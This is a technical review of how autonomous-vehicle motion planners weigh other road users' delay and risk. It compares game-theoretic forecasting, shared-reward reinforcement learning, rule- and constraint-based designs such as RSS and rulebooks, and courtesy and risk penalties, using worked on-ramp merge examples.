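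Here $w$ is the weight of a path, $R$ is its reward and $c$ is a confidence between 0 and 1. After ten rounds the weights approximate a Nash equilibrium. If one path keeps scoring 1 point more than another, a confidence of 1 multiplies its relative weight by about 22,000 over the ten rounds, while a confidence of 0.1 multiplies it by 2.7. BIBeR sets the confidence for each driver by checking which forecast, the reweighted or the original, has better matched the driver's movements. If H does not respond as the game predicts, the planner relies more on the original forecast.

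BIBeR derives the vehicle's influence on other road users from an assumed reward, so it does not treat correlations in recorded driving as effects of the vehicle's actions, as an ego-conditioned network can. Its predictions are still only as accurate as the assumed reward. On 30 lane changes among learned traffic models, BIBeR scored 70.0 out of 100, against 63.4 for a planner that chose from the same kind of candidates using constant-velocity forecasts. On a random sample of ordinary scenes, BIBeR scored lower than that planner, at 86.5 against 89.5. Each road user's $R$ covers only that road user's own clearance, progress and comfort. The vehicle uses H's reward to help predict H's behavior, but picks the plan that is best for itself.

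In August 2026, Mustafa and colleagues used SMART, a network that forecasts step by step, in the sampling planner already described. The planners they compared it with used the same network and control method, so differences in the results come from how each planner used the forecasts. Besides the merges, they simulated left turns across oncoming traffic. The full planner had no collisions in 20 runs and got stuck once. The planner with a fixed forecast collided once and got stuck three times. The three partly conditioned planners each collided once or twice and got stuck in two to six runs.

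They warn that ego-conditioning tends to make a planner aggressive, because it amounts to a leader-follower game in which the vehicle leads. To counter this, they consider several possible reactions, including refusal, and update the probabilities along each plan. Uncertainty about H's reaction raises the estimated collision risk, so the planner favours movements that reveal H's intentions early, without a separate reward for probing.

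The planner's objective leaves out what H and F lose, which may matter for its merging results. After an on-ramp merge, its car was on average 7 metres from the other car, compared with nearly 15 for the planner with a fixed forecast. It may have saved some of its time by making the other driver less comfortable, but nobody measured comfort.

INTERACT, from September 2026, needs far fewer queries. It builds five sample plans, called anchors, from the lanes on the map and a range of target speeds. It queries SMART once for each anchor, then keeps that forecast fixed while it searches for better versions of the anchor. The search runs for ten rounds, each trying 24 variations and keeping the best six as the basis for the next round, so five queries cover 1,200 candidate plans.

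This relies on the assumption that other drivers respond to the general intention of a manoeuvre and hardly at all to its exact shape. To keep the forecast valid, INTERACT subtracts a charge for straying from the anchor:

$$J(\tau) = S(\tau, \hat{Y}) - \lambda\, \bar{d}(\tau, \text{anchor})$$

$S$ is the driving score, $\hat{Y}$ is the forecast for the anchor, and $\bar{d}$ is the average distance between the plan and the anchor. With $\lambda$ set to zero, the vehicle made more progress, but the rate at which it kept a safe time to collision fell by 6.3 points on a set of hard nuPlan scenes and by 6.7 points on the interactive lane changes. The search had found plans that scored well only because the forecast no longer applied to them.

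Distelzweig and colleagues also swapped the forecast while leaving the rest of the planner alone.

| Forecast in INTERACT | Hard nuPlan scenes | Interactive lane changes |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioned on the anchor | 85.4 | 89.1 |
| Learned but not conditioned | 85.5 | 84.7 |
| Constant velocity | 84.1 | 85.3 |

Conditioning made no real difference on the hard scenes but raised the score by over 4 points on the lane changes. With only 30 lane changes, a few scenarios could account for much of that gain. The unconditioned forecast scored lower entirely because of slower progress, with no extra collisions. BIBeR's best variant scored 84.5 on the same lane changes. Ten prediction steps at 17 milliseconds each, plus the time to build and refine the anchors, take about 236 milliseconds, which is too slow to replan ten times a second.

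INTERACT's score counts collisions, lane-keeping, progress and comfort for the vehicle alone, so in the gap case the vehicle would have no reason to slow for the ramp driver. INTERACT's forecasts of how H and F would move under each anchor already contain most of the information needed for a welfare sum. A designer could add to the score the difference between H's predicted delay when the vehicle merges and when it waits.

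However, if the forecast stays fixed during the refinement, a welfare version of INTERACT would omit F's extra loss entirely, because that loss arises only when H drops back further. It would count H's loss nearly correctly if H makes a best response. The envelope theorem implies that, in that case, a small change of plan changes H's loss by almost the same amount whether or not the planner updates H's response.

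### Training with a shared reward

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards and gradually comes to favour the actions that lead to more reward. The result is a policy, a function that turns the current situation directly into an action. Many methods learn a value for each action $a$ in each state $s$:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \,\bigr]$$

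Here $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next state, and $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count a little less. H's reaction helps determine $s'$. If H often refuses and the vehicle crashes, the value of moving in goes down, although nothing in the program represents H's refusal separately.

Training in simulation avoids the causal error that arises in learning from recordings, because the vehicle chooses when to move in, including when no human would, and records what follows. It learns how its action affects simulated drivers, which is useful only as far as those drivers resemble real ones.

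In 2021, Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021), in *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, trained four automated cars to help another vehicle merge. This is the gap case with several helpers. Each car's reward was

$$R = r\cos\varphi + \bigl(R^{AV}\sin\theta + R^{HV}\cos\theta\bigr)\sin\varphi$$

where $r$ is the car's own reward, and $R^{AV}$ and $R^{HV}$ are the totals for other automated cars and for human drivers. They set $\theta$ to 45° so that neither group had priority. At that setting, $\varphi$ would have to be about 55° for the car's own reward to get the same weight as everyone else's. But the formula also divides each human driver's reward according to distance, so no angle makes it an equally weighted sum. A bonus for a successful merge outweighed everything else.

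The automated cars learned to work together to make a gap. In one run, a car slowed down and changed lanes to let the merging vehicle in, then changed lanes again to get round slower traffic, while the others sped up to make room. A human-driven vehicle failed to merge in 12.2% of test runs when all four cars were trained this way, compared with 74.4% when only one was. Cars also travelled farther on average with all four trained, 334 metres against 269, so making room did not hold up traffic overall.

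The size of that difference depends heavily on the test's design. Toghi and colleagues chose situations in which no single car could open a gap, and a vehicle that failed to merge hit a barrier at the end of the ramp. They chose $\varphi$ to minimise crashes and failed merges rather than to maximise everyone's welfare. The simulated human drivers followed fixed rules for keeping their distance and changing lanes, and mostly did not slow for the merging vehicle, so the automated cars learned not to rely on them. If human drivers made room more often, automated cars using the same policy might make unnecessary sacrifices.

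In *RACE-SM*, Poots (2024) used the same kind of angle to train a single vehicle to merge. The vehicle's own reward favoured speed without closing on the car ahead. The reward for the surrounding cars favoured a large gap, a position near its middle and a speed no lower than the car behind. A crash carried a 20-point penalty. Poots then tested each setting on 100 simulated merges.

| Angle | Collisions | Hard braking by someone | Average merging speed |
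|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (selfish) | 1% | 9% | 21.4 m/s |
| 45° | 0% | 2% | 24.1 m/s |
| 90° (altruistic) | 0% | 7% | 24.7 m/s |

The middle setting looks best, but if 0° and 45° were equally good, chance would produce a gap as wide as 9 to 2 about 6% of the time. The selfish vehicle also merged slowest even though its reward favoured speed, so training may not have found the best policy for that reward.

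An angle of 45° gives equal weight to two scores that Poots designed, which have no common unit and do not measure anyone's delay. The surrounding cars' score covers only the cars immediately ahead of and behind the gap, so it leaves out F. The simulator takes over the vehicle once the merge is complete, and later braking by cars further back never affects the reward.

*Trust-MARL* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later made the sharing conditional. It mixes a car's own reward with an average of its neighbours' rewards, weighted by how much the car trusts each neighbour. Trust rises when a neighbour's action helps the car reach its goal and falls when it doesn't. If the car trusts H at 0.9 and F at 0.3, H's reward counts three times as much as F's. This reciprocity may encourage cooperation, but a utilitarian would count an unhelpful driver's lost second in full. The simulated human drivers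 follow the same kind of fixed rules as in Toghi's work.

Policies without a separate driver model can now compete with the best planners. TerraZero learned by self-play, in which a policy trains by driving among copies of itself. In the comparison by Distelzweig and colleagues, TerraZero scored 94.2 on a standard nuPlan test, against 93.2 for INTERACT. It also led on 80 hand-made difficult scenes, by 70.9 to 58.3, but INTERACT won on the full set of 335 such scenes, by 79.1 to 71.3.

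### What is lost without an explicit driver model

Suppose a trained vehicle keeps waiting on the ramp when it could merge. With an explicit planner, engineers could see that the estimate of $p$ was 0.7 and that merging required 0.8, and they could check the 0.7 against how often drivers really yield. With a learned policy, they could see only that it favours waiting. The policy may underestimate H's willingness to yield, or it may have learned to give H's time too much weight. These errors need different remedies, but the vehicle's behaviour on the ramp looks the same in both cases.

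A learned policy is also slower to correct. When the official value of time changes or a better driver model becomes available, the designer of an explicit planner can edit one number or swap in the new model. The policy was trained with the old value or model, so it normally needs more training.

One partial remedy is to make the policy produce forecasts as well. *Interactive Autonomous Navigation with Internal State Inference and Interactivity Estimation* (2023) adds a prediction task to reinforcement learning. The network forecasts how each nearby car will move with the autonomous vehicle present and with it absent, and the difference measures the vehicle's influence. A welfare planner could use this difference to estimate how much the vehicle reduces other people's welfare. But the vehicle is present in every training scene, so no data can directly confirm the forecasts that assume it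 is absent.

Engineers can also look for a driver model inside a finished policy. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes small models, called probes, that read predictions about nearby cars from a network's internal activity. The researchers altered that activity, either to make another car appear to be heading into the vehicle's path or to correct a wrong prediction, and checked whether the vehicle's plan changed. The plan changed in 37 of 58 cases for a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and in similar shares for two other kinds of learned policy. These networks seem to contain predictions that affect their plans, but altering a prediction often left the plan unchanged, so an engineer who found a sensible forecast of H inside a policy could not assume that the policy was acting on it.

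## Putting rules on the plan: constraint-based designs

A forecast of what H will do can be wrong, whether it comes from a game, a network or a simulator, and a planner that maximises expected welfare will still act on it. Constraint-based designs limit the harm a wrong forecast can cause by ruling out certain plans, however good their predicted results.

Gerdes and Thornton compare cost functions to consequentialism, and constraints to deontology, the view that people have duties regardless of the results. They doubt that a single cost function can cover everything. To minimise harm, the planner would have to predict what every possible collision would do to every person involved, but its sensors may not detect a pedestrian's posture or a cyclist's helmet. Better information can also cause problems. In an example they take from the researcher Noah Goodall, a vehicle chooses to hit a motorcyclist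 with a helmet instead of one without, because the rider with the helmet is more likely to survive. Vehicles that did this regularly would discourage people from wearing helmets.

Very unequal weights also cause numerical problems. If a collision is weighted far more heavily than a change of steering, the solver may produce extreme or rapidly changing commands. The welfare sum is prone to this because it gives a death so much weight. A change of one in a billion in the estimated risk of death between planning steps can by itself reverse a merging decision.

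Weights can hide priorities as well. Someone who reads that a collision costs a million and a sharp turn costs one can't easily tell whether the planner would ever accept a small risk of a collision for a smoother ride. Gerdes and Thornton would make avoiding collisions a constraint, which the vehicle must meet however abruptly it has to steer. They propose three rules, modelled on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics:

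1. The vehicle should not collide with a pedestrian or cyclist.
2. It should not collide with another vehicle, unless avoiding that collision would break rule 1.
3. It should not collide with any other object, unless avoiding that collision would break rule 1 or 2.

A planner can follow these rules by classifying objects, without predicting injuries. But it will sometimes choose the more harmful collision, a drawback Gerdes and Thornton accept. Read literally, the rules require a vehicle to hit an oncoming car head-on if the only alternative is to brush against a cyclist at walking pace.

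### When no plan obeys every rule

Constraints can leave a vehicle unable to proceed. Gerdes and Thornton simulate a car on a two-lane road with an obstacle in its lane. If both lane boundaries are hard constraints, the car brakes to a stop and stays there, and the drivers behind it face a larger obstacle. If 20 of them each lose a minute, obeying the lane markings has caused 1,200 person-seconds of delay. If crossing a boundary only adds a penalty, the car can pass on the left when nobody is coming, or use the shoulder. Thornton (2018), in *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, tested these design choices with a real vehicle on a blocked road with a double yellow line.

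The 2016 chapter therefore suggests treating collision avoidance as a constraint and traffic laws as costs. Human drivers already weigh those laws against other aims, for example when they cross a double yellow line to pass a double-parked car.

Even a constraint against collisions needs a fallback, because the planner must do something when every plan breaks a rule. The usual solution is a slack variable, which measures how far a plan breaks a constraint:

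$$\min_{\tau,\,s}\; J(\tau) + \sum_j w_j s_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_j(\tau) \le s_j,\;\; s_j \ge 0$$

Here $g_j(\tau)$ is positive when plan $\tau$ breaks rule $j$, $s_j$ is the slack and $w_j$ is its penalty weight. Large enough weights work like the steep penalty described earlier, and leave the planner's choice unchanged as long as some plan obeys every rule. If no plan does, the planner trades one violation off against another, as a consequentialist would, and its choice depends largely on the weights. For example, if the penalty is 1,000 for each metre over a lane boundary and 1 million for each metre of missing clearance from a pedestrian, the planner treats crossing the line by a metre as equal to losing a millimetre of clearance.

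### Safe distances

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of constraints called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) at Mobileye, a developer of self-driving systems. RSS turns common-sense rules, such as not hitting anyone from behind and not cutting in recklessly, into formulas. For two cars in the same lane, the minimum safe gap is

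$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r t + \tfrac{1}{2} a t^2 + \frac{(v_r + a t)^2}{2 b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2 b_{\max}}\right)$$

The rear car travels at $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$. The formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes at up to $b_{\max}$. The rear car takes $t$ seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to $a$ during that time, and then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder.

Suppose the vehicle has merged ahead of H and both are travelling at 25 metres per second. H takes 1 second to respond, may accelerate at 2 metres per second squared in the meantime and then brakes at 4, while the vehicle could brake at 8. The gap must be at least 78 metres. A gap of 48 metres is enough if the designer assumes that H would brake at 6 instead of 4.

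The formula therefore contains a coarse agent model, which bounds what a driver might reasonably do without predicting what H will do. If someone exceeds those bounds, the guarantee fails, but very wide bounds would bring traffic to a halt. With no limit on how hard the front car might brake, the last term disappears, and everyone must treat the car ahead as if it were standing still. In the example, that raises the gap to 117 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values.

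Within the bounds, they prove that cars never collide if they all respond properly. A proof is attractive because road testing can't give the same assurance. To show that a vehicle causes no more than one fatality per billion hours of driving, a company would need to test it for roughly 30 billion miles, and repeat the testing whenever it changed the planner's code.

RSS allows the vehicle to affect other people. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the stricter rule that a car may enter only a gap wide enough for everyone else to carry on undisturbed, because automated vehicles following it would block traffic. *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (2025) comes close to that stricter rule. Its safety filter assumes that other cars will hold their speed, and it makes the vehicle brake rather than move into a space that one of them is about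 to pass through.

RSS would let a car enter a junction from a side road as long as the driver with priority can stop in time. At the ramp, the test is whether H can brake in time, so the probability $p$ that H will yield willingly has no effect. The vehicle may therefore make H brake quite hard, and neither H's discomfort nor F's delay counts against the plan. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the method, acknowledges that the responses RSS prescribes can be harsh and uncomfortable.

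### Ranked rules

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) developed rulebooks for the self-driving company nuTonomy in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. A rulebook ranks rules instead of weighting them. Each rule scores outcomes by how badly they violate it. A speed rule might multiply the time spent above the limit by the size of the excess, and a harm rule might measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. Once the designer has put the rules in a complete order, the planner minimises violations of the top rule, breaks ties with the second rule, and continues down the list. It always has a least bad plan, so it needs no separate fallback. But an outcome includes the path of every road user, so the planner still has to predict those paths.

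The ranking can make a collision worse. In one test, two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead of the car, too close for it to stop. With a single rule against collisions, the planner swerved towards the vehicle in the opposite lane, which gave it more distance to slow down. When avoiding collisions that were the car's fault took priority over avoiding those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and collided at a higher speed with a vehicle coming the wrong way. Fault does not change how badly people are hurt, so it would not justify the faster crash under a welfare objective.

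nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. They consider almost every priority below human safety open to debate, and think that regulators should set the most important ones after public discussion. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for such planners, suggests that the order may also have to change with the situation. An ambulance on duty may need to put progress above staying on its own side of the road. In dense traffic, it may become more important for other drivers to be able to read the vehicle's intentions.

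A strict ranking has an odd effect when outcomes are uncertain. Two plans hardly ever carry exactly the same risk of a collision, so the top rule nearly always decides. The planner would delay everyone by a minute to reduce the risk of death by one in a trillion, which is worth about 0.002 person-seconds at the official rate. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, avoids this by giving each rule a threshold:

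$$e_i(\tau) = \max\bigl(0,\; q_i(\tau) - \gamma_i\bigr)$$

Here $q_i$ is the plan's risk under rule $i$, $\gamma_i$ is the acceptable level and $e_i$ is the excess over that level. All plans at or below $\gamma_i$ tie on rule $i$, so the choice among them depends on the lower-ranked rules. A designer could rank the welfare sum last and use it to choose among the plans that are safe enough.

Each rule can measure risk in its own way. Wongpiromsarn tests the method on a simulated highway merge, with rules for collisions, headway, comfort and how hard the car behind has to brake. The test measures risk with conditional value at risk, which averages only the worst outcomes. Suppose H brakes at 1 metre per second squared in 95 of 100 predicted futures and at 6 in the other five. The overall average is 1.25, but the average of the worst 5% is 6. A limit of 3 on the overall average would allow the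 merge, but the same limit on conditional value at risk would forbid it.

*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) approximates a ranking of rules with slack penalties, because solving for each rank in turn takes longer. It sorts the rules into tiers for safety, traffic law, comfort and efficiency, with much higher penalties in the upper tiers. A large enough gain in comfort can therefore still outweigh the penalty for breaking a safety rule.

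They also penalize the square of each violation, so very small violations carry almost no penalty. In the earlier example, each metre taken from a 10-metre gap saved 1.5 seconds, and a penalty of 2 per metre preserved the whole gap. With a penalty of 2 per square metre, the planner shortens the gap by 37.5 centimetres. Even with a penalty of 100 per square metre, it shortens the gap by 7.5 millimetres.

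In exchange, the solver works more reliably, with a median time of 28 milliseconds, and the planner records how far it broke each rule. On 150 recorded traffic scenes, the planner obeyed the safety and traffic rules about as well on average as the recorded human drivers, though it did 2 to 3 percentage points worse on a few rules, such as keeping to the speed limit. It forecasts that other cars will hold their speed, so it can't represent H yielding to the vehicle.

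### Limits on the probability of harm

A designer can also cap the probability of a bad event:

$$P(\text{bad event} \mid \tau) \le \varepsilon$$

Müller and Buchholz (2019), in *A Risk and Comfort Optimizing Motion Planning Scheme for Merging Scenarios*, cap the chance that the vehicle will finish a merge too close to the car ahead or behind. Among the plans that meet the cap, their planner balances the remaining risk against a smooth ride. If no plan meets it, the vehicle stops at the yield line. The planner must check the cap while the vehicle can still stop there, because after that the vehicle is committed to the merge. The agent model is again a constant-speed forecast, but with a margin of error that the planner uses to calculate the probabilities.

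In the ramp case, suppose H has to brake hard only when H refuses to yield and the vehicle aborts. If a rule allows the vehicle to make H brake hard in at most 5% of attempts, then $p$ must be at least 0.95.

| $p$ | Welfare planner | Planner with the 5% limit | Person-seconds forgone because of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | waits | waits | 0 |
| 0.85 | moves in | waits | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | moves in | waits | 1.5 |
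| 0.94 | moves in | waits | 2.1 |
| 0.97 | moves in | moves in | 0 |

A purely selfish planner moves in at any $p$ above 0.57. Compared with that planner, the limit raises welfare when $p$ is between 0.57 and 0.8 and lowers it when $p$ is between 0.8 and 0.95.

The limit gives up 1.5 person-seconds when the forecast is 0.9, but it provides some protection against an overconfident forecast. In the invented recordings used earlier, where the network forecast a $p$ of 0.87 when the correct value was 0.62, the limit would have made the vehicle wait and avoided the average loss of 2.7 person-seconds. When the forecast is 0.9, the limit raises welfare if H yields less than 80% of the time. A designer who knew that the forecast was that far off would correct it, so the limit is most useful to someone who suspects an error but can't measure it.

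The limit can also make up for something missing from the welfare sum. When the sum included a one-in-a-billion risk of death, the welfare planner's own threshold was about 0.95. If that risk is real, the limit barely reduces welfare.

But a limit doesn't help when the forecast is very confident and badly wrong. If the network predicts 0.97 and the truth is 0.7, the vehicle wrongly moves in under either design. *CARGO* (2026), which trains cars to cooperate in on-ramp merges and corrects their risky actions, also depends on a learned model. It had 56% fewer crashes than the best competing method in dense simulated traffic, but its safety guarantees hold only if the model's errors stay within bounds. Drawing more samples from a biased model does not remove the bias. A pessimistic forecast doesn't ensure safety either. Mustafa and colleagues found that their planner with a fixed forecast consistently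 overestimated risk but was still among the planners that collided on the on-ramp.

None of these limits helps the ramp driver in the gap case. A vehicle that keeps its speed breaks no rule, so a constraint-based planner that otherwise serves its own passenger never slows, and the 3 person-seconds are lost. To recover them, the designer must add a rule requiring courtesy or have the planner maximise welfare among the permitted plans.

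### Maximising welfare among permitted actions

Kim and colleagues defend the second option on philosophical grounds. They treat maximising utility as one duty among others, so an agent compares only the actions that its other duties permit. An action $A$ in circumstances $C$ satisfies the utility principle if the agent can rationally believe that, for every alternative $A'$,

$$E(C, A') \;\Rightarrow\; u(C, A) \ge u(C, A')$$

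Here $u$ is the total expected utility for everyone affected. $E(C, A')$ means that the alternative is available, that the agent could generalise it and that it respects other people's autonomy. The chosen action must also pass the generalisation and autonomy tests. For an autonomous vehicle, the agent is the designer of the software.

An agent can generalise an action if the reasons for it would still hold when everyone with those reasons did the same. Using an ambulance siren on every trip to arrive sooner would fail this test because, if all ambulance drivers did it, other drivers would learn to ignore sirens. If a merging policy relies on people yielding, it passes only if they would still yield when every merging car used it.

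To respect autonomy, the agent must not do what it is bound to believe will defeat another person's ethical plans without their informed consent. Kim and colleagues imagine a pedestrian running in front of a car while another car follows close behind. Braking might cause a rear-end crash, but not braking is certain to kill or seriously injure the pedestrian, so the driver must brake. The test depends on whether a good outcome is possible, however improbable. A utilitarian will object that the probability of the rear-end crash and the number of people in the car behind should count. The test is also very weak in a merge, because H might yield. Moving in therefore doesn't violate H's autonomy even when $p$ is only 0.3, and the decision depends on the utility principle.

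Their own traffic example works this way. In some places, drivers think it wrong to enter a busy road from a side street without waiting for a gap, while in others, drivers on the main road expect it and make room. Where nobody expects it, entering without a gap may cause an accident, so waiting has the higher expected utility. Local opinion matters because it helps to predict how people will respond. In the ramp case, local custom would affect the decision through $p$. A vehicle with the same welfare objective might correctly merge where drivers yield 95% of the time and wait where they yield half the time.

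### The duty of care

D'Amato, Dancel, Gerdes and colleagues (2022) base the rules in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* on law. Drivers already owe other road users a duty of care, which means taking reasonable care not to harm them. The vehicle must keep this duty to each person, and may not break it towards one person to resolve a conflict with another. It must also obey explicit traffic laws, unless breaking one is necessary to avoid an imminent collision and puts nobody else at risk. Where the law leaves room for judgement, the vehicle should improve its own mobility or that of others without creating an unreasonable risk.

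This is stricter about traffic law than the 2016 chapter, which treated such laws as costs. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), Gerdes says that an automated vehicle has no legal basis for speeding just because the drivers around it do. Where the law lets drivers cross the centre line to get round an obstruction, the planner can still pass a double-parked car without treating the law as a cost, by counting the car as an obstruction.

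If a cyclist strays into its path, the vehicle may cross a double yellow line into an empty lane, but it may not swerve into an oncoming car, even if the planner predicts that swerving would do less harm. Gerdes argues that the oncoming driver has obeyed the law and has no part in the conflict. The vehicle should do everything it physically can to avoid the cyclist without involving anyone else.

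D'Amato and colleagues support this with the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's view that individual rights take priority over utility, and they note that American traffic law does not require drivers to minimise total harm to society. But the law sometimes weighs harms. In Florida, a driver who breaks the law out of necessity has a defence only if the harm avoided outweighs the harm caused. The proposed principles reduce that comparison to whether a collision occurs.

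Gerdes (2023), in *How Duty of Care Defines Society’s Top-Level Safety Requirement for Automated Vehicles*, argues that the duty of care already defines how safe a vehicle must be. Engineers would translate it into a minimum distance from other road users that depends on speed, road conditions and what people can reasonably expect of each other. D'Amato and colleagues think the RSS distance is larger than the law requires, because it is meant to guarantee that no collision occurs. Neither distance determines how many seconds H should lose to save the vehicle's passenger six.

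A utilitarian can accept many of these rules because of their results, and several of the arguments for them are already about results. Planners can't reliably predict who will be hurt in a crash, people will trust vehicles that don't weigh their lives against others', and legislators can change how law-abiding vehicles drive by changing the law. A planner that broke the rules whenever it predicted a better result might do more harm than one that always followed them.

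The two views disagree when the forecasts are good. Suppose hitting the cyclist would be fatal in 90% of cases, while swerving would kill the oncoming driver in 1% of cases and never kill anyone else. If the planner could predict this reliably, a utilitarian would want a rule that allowed it to swerve, but the duty of care would still forbid swerving. The 5% limit on the ramp raises the same question with less at stake. If tests showed that H does yield in 90% of the cases where the forecast is 0.9, and that the added risk of a crash was negligible, a utilitarian would relax the limit. Someone who thinks H has a right not to face more than a 5% chance of having to brake hard would keep it.

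## Charging the plan for harm to others: penalty-based designs

A constraint treats all plans within its limit alike. If a rule lets the vehicle make H brake hard in at most 5% of merges, it treats a 4% chance the same as a 1% chance and rules out a 6% chance whatever the gain. A penalty has no cut-off. It grows with the harm to others, and the vehicle goes ahead if its gain exceeds the penalty. Published designs mainly penalize inconvenience, such as having to brake or wait, or the risk of injury in a collision.

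### Inconvenience above a baseline

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, proposed a courtesy penalty to correct a side effect of better driver models. Planners that predicted other cars and kept out of their way had been too cautious, but planners that knew people would yield began to cut them off. Sun and colleagues kept the nested method, in which the human driver makes a best response $h^*$, and changed what the vehicle minimises:

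$$J(\tau) = C_V(\tau, h^*) + \lambda \max\bigl(0,\; C_H(\tau, h^*) - C_H^{0}\bigr)$$

Here $C_V$ is the vehicle's own cost, $C_H$ is the human driver's cost, $C_H^0$ is a baseline, and $\lambda$ is the weight on each unit of inconvenience. The objective penalizes the vehicle for raising the driver's cost above the baseline but does not reward it for lowering that cost below the baseline.

The baseline is the lowest cost the driver could have reached in an imagined situation. Sun and colleagues tried three.

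| Baseline | What the planner imagines |
|---|---|
| Absent | The vehicle is not on the road |
| Fully helpful | The vehicle does whatever is best for the driver |
| Carrying on | The vehicle keeps repeating its last action, such as holding its speed |

They considered adding the driver's cost to the vehicle's, as a welfare objective would, but decided against it because this would penalize the vehicle for costs it had not caused and might make it too cautious. But the baseline is the same for every plan the planner compares, so subtracting it can't change which plan is best. If H is stuck behind a slow lorry and will lose ten seconds whatever the vehicle does, those ten seconds add the same amount to every plan's cost.

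The courtesy term can rank plans differently from adding $\lambda$ times the driver's cost only because it ignores improvements beyond the baseline. No plan can be better for the driver than the fully helpful baseline, so with that baseline the two rankings are the same. With the absent baseline, they differ only if some plan leaves the driver better off than if the vehicle were not there, for instance by holding back another car. Of the three, only the carrying-on baseline often changes the ranking.

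Sun and colleagues also appeal to prospect theory, a psychological theory which holds that people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. A welfare function can account for this by giving losses extra weight, but this doesn't justify ignoring gains. In the gap case, if each lost second counted double, slowing for the ramp driver would count as a loss of 4 for the passenger and 2 for F, which together would equal the ramp driver's gain of 6.

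In a simulated lane change, the selfish vehicle merged just ahead of the human driver, who had to brake. As $\lambda$ rose, the vehicle left a larger gap and the driver braked less, until the driver could hold a steady speed. When the driver started out slightly faster, the courteous vehicle merged behind. In a left turn across the driver's path, the selfish vehicle turned at once and made the driver brake, while the courteous one waited in the middle of the intersection. The simulated driver always responded as the planner expected, so these runs show the penalty's effect when the driver model is right.

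In another simulation, the vehicle delays a car that the penalty leaves out. An obstacle blocks the vehicle's lane, a human driver is approaching in the opposite lane, and another car is waiting behind the vehicle. With a high enough $\lambda$, the vehicle backs up to block the car behind until the human driver has passed. The penalty covers only the human driver, so the planner gives no weight to the blocked car's delay. Sun and colleagues suggest that this behavior might suit cases in which people have priority over other automated cars, but doubt that it is practical on real roads.

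They then tested whether courtesy helps explain how people drive, using 153 recorded lane changes on Interstate 80 in California. From 100 of these they learned two cost functions by inverse reinforcement learning. One covered speed, comfort, distance from the target lane and closeness to other cars, and the other added the courtesy term. On the remaining 53 lane changes, the function with the courtesy term produced paths closer to those people had driven and left larger gaps for the car behind. Because they did not use those 53 for learning, the improvement is not just the result of an extra term fitting the training data better. But it may reflect self-protection rather than courtesy, because the term for closeness to other cars ignores speed, and a driver may avoid cutting in ahead of a fast car simply to avoid being hit from behind.

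### The baseline in the two worked cases

In the ramp case all three baselines agree, because H and F lose nothing if the vehicle is absent or stays on the ramp. Moving in can only make them worse off, so the penalty has no gains to ignore. If it covers both of them, $\lambda$ has the same effect as the selfishness factor $\alpha$, with $\lambda = (1-\alpha)/\alpha$. The threshold for $p$ is therefore the same as for the welfare sum, 0.57 at $\lambda = 0$ and 0.80 at $\lambda = 1$, and the vehicle never moves in when $\lambda$ is 2 or more. Sun and colleagues' penalty covers only one driver. If that driver is H, the threshold at $\lambda = 1$ falls to 0.73, and the vehicle makes some merges that leave the three people worse off in total.

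In the gap case, the choice of baseline determines what the vehicle does. Suppose the ramp driver could merge as quickly if the vehicle were absent as they can when the vehicle slows. With $\lambda = 1$, the costs in person-seconds are as follows.

| Baseline | Cost of keeping speed | Cost of slowing | Vehicle's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent or fully helpful | 6 | 2 + 1 = 3 | slows |
| Carrying on | 0 | 2 + 1 = 3 | keeps its speed |

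With the absent or fully helpful baseline, the ramp driver's wait counts as an inconvenience that the vehicle causes, and the vehicle slows whenever $\lambda$ is above 0.4. With the carrying-on baseline, the wait is already part of the baseline. Letting the driver in would count as a benefit, which the design does not reward, so no value of $\lambda$ makes the vehicle slow. Sun and colleagues found the same difference in a simulation where a human driver wanted to turn right into the path of the vehicle. The vehicle went first with the carrying-on baseline and gave way with the other two.

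The carrying-on baseline, which assumes that the vehicle repeats its last action, has another flaw when the vehicle replans. Once the vehicle has started to cut in, continuing becomes the new baseline and adds no penalty. A planner that updates ten times a second could therefore incur a penalty for starting an aggressive merge but none for finishing it. A designer could avoid this by fixing the baseline before the manoeuvre begins.

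### Pricing the risk of a collision

A plan can cause harms other than delay and braking. Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, gives the example of a car driving between a truck and a cyclist. Moving away from the cyclist lowers the cyclist's risk but raises the risk to the car's passenger, because it brings the car closer to the truck. The invented figures below, in risk per billion trips, leave out the truck driver, who is in little danger.

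| Position | Passenger | Cyclist | Total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the truck | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| In the middle | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Near the cyclist | 1 | 12 | 13 | 11 |

In one example, a car passes between a cyclist and a truck. A selfish planner drives near the cyclist, a utilitarian planner that minimises total risk drives near the truck, and one that minimises inequality drives in the middle. Here the utilitarian planner puts more risk on the passenger than the one that minimises inequality.

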